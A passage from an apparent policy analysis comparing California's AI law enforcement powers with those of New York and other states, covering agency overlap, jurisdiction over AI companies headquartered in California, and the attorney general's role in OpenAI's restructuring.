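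State law settles part of this overlap. The attorney general can require the privacy agency to pause a case so that he can handle it himself. But once the agency has issued a decision against a business, he can't seek civil penalties under the privacy act for the same violation.

There is less overlap on catastrophic risk, where the bigger danger is that Cal OES won't share a report the attorney general needs. New York's financial regulator can also choose whether to share reports with Attorney General Letitia James. But it can write rules and penalise a large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement, so New York depends less on the attorney general to make its law work.

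### What sets California apart

California's clearest advantage has been its AI statutes. Cease and colleagues called SB 53 the first law of its kind in the country, and the office can also enforce laws on training data, deepfakes and children's chatbots. That lead is shrinking, because New York will have a version of SB 53 from 1 January 2027, with shorter deadlines and higher penalties, and Connecticut's law covers some of the same subjects as California's chatbot and transparency laws.

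California's location gives it an advantage that other states would find harder to copy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia are all headquartered there. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), people can generally sue a company in the state where it has its main office, even over conduct elsewhere. Other states usually have to connect the claim to something the company did there. Florida can do that easily when a Floridian uses ChatGPT, but less easily when the complaint concerns an experiment on computers elsewhere that harmed a company in a third state. California can also compel local engineers and managers to testify without asking another state's court for help.

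The 2025 memorandum also gives Bonta some power over OpenAI's structure. Only Delaware's attorney general had a comparable role in the restructuring. Bonta would keep that power even if he closed the AI program.
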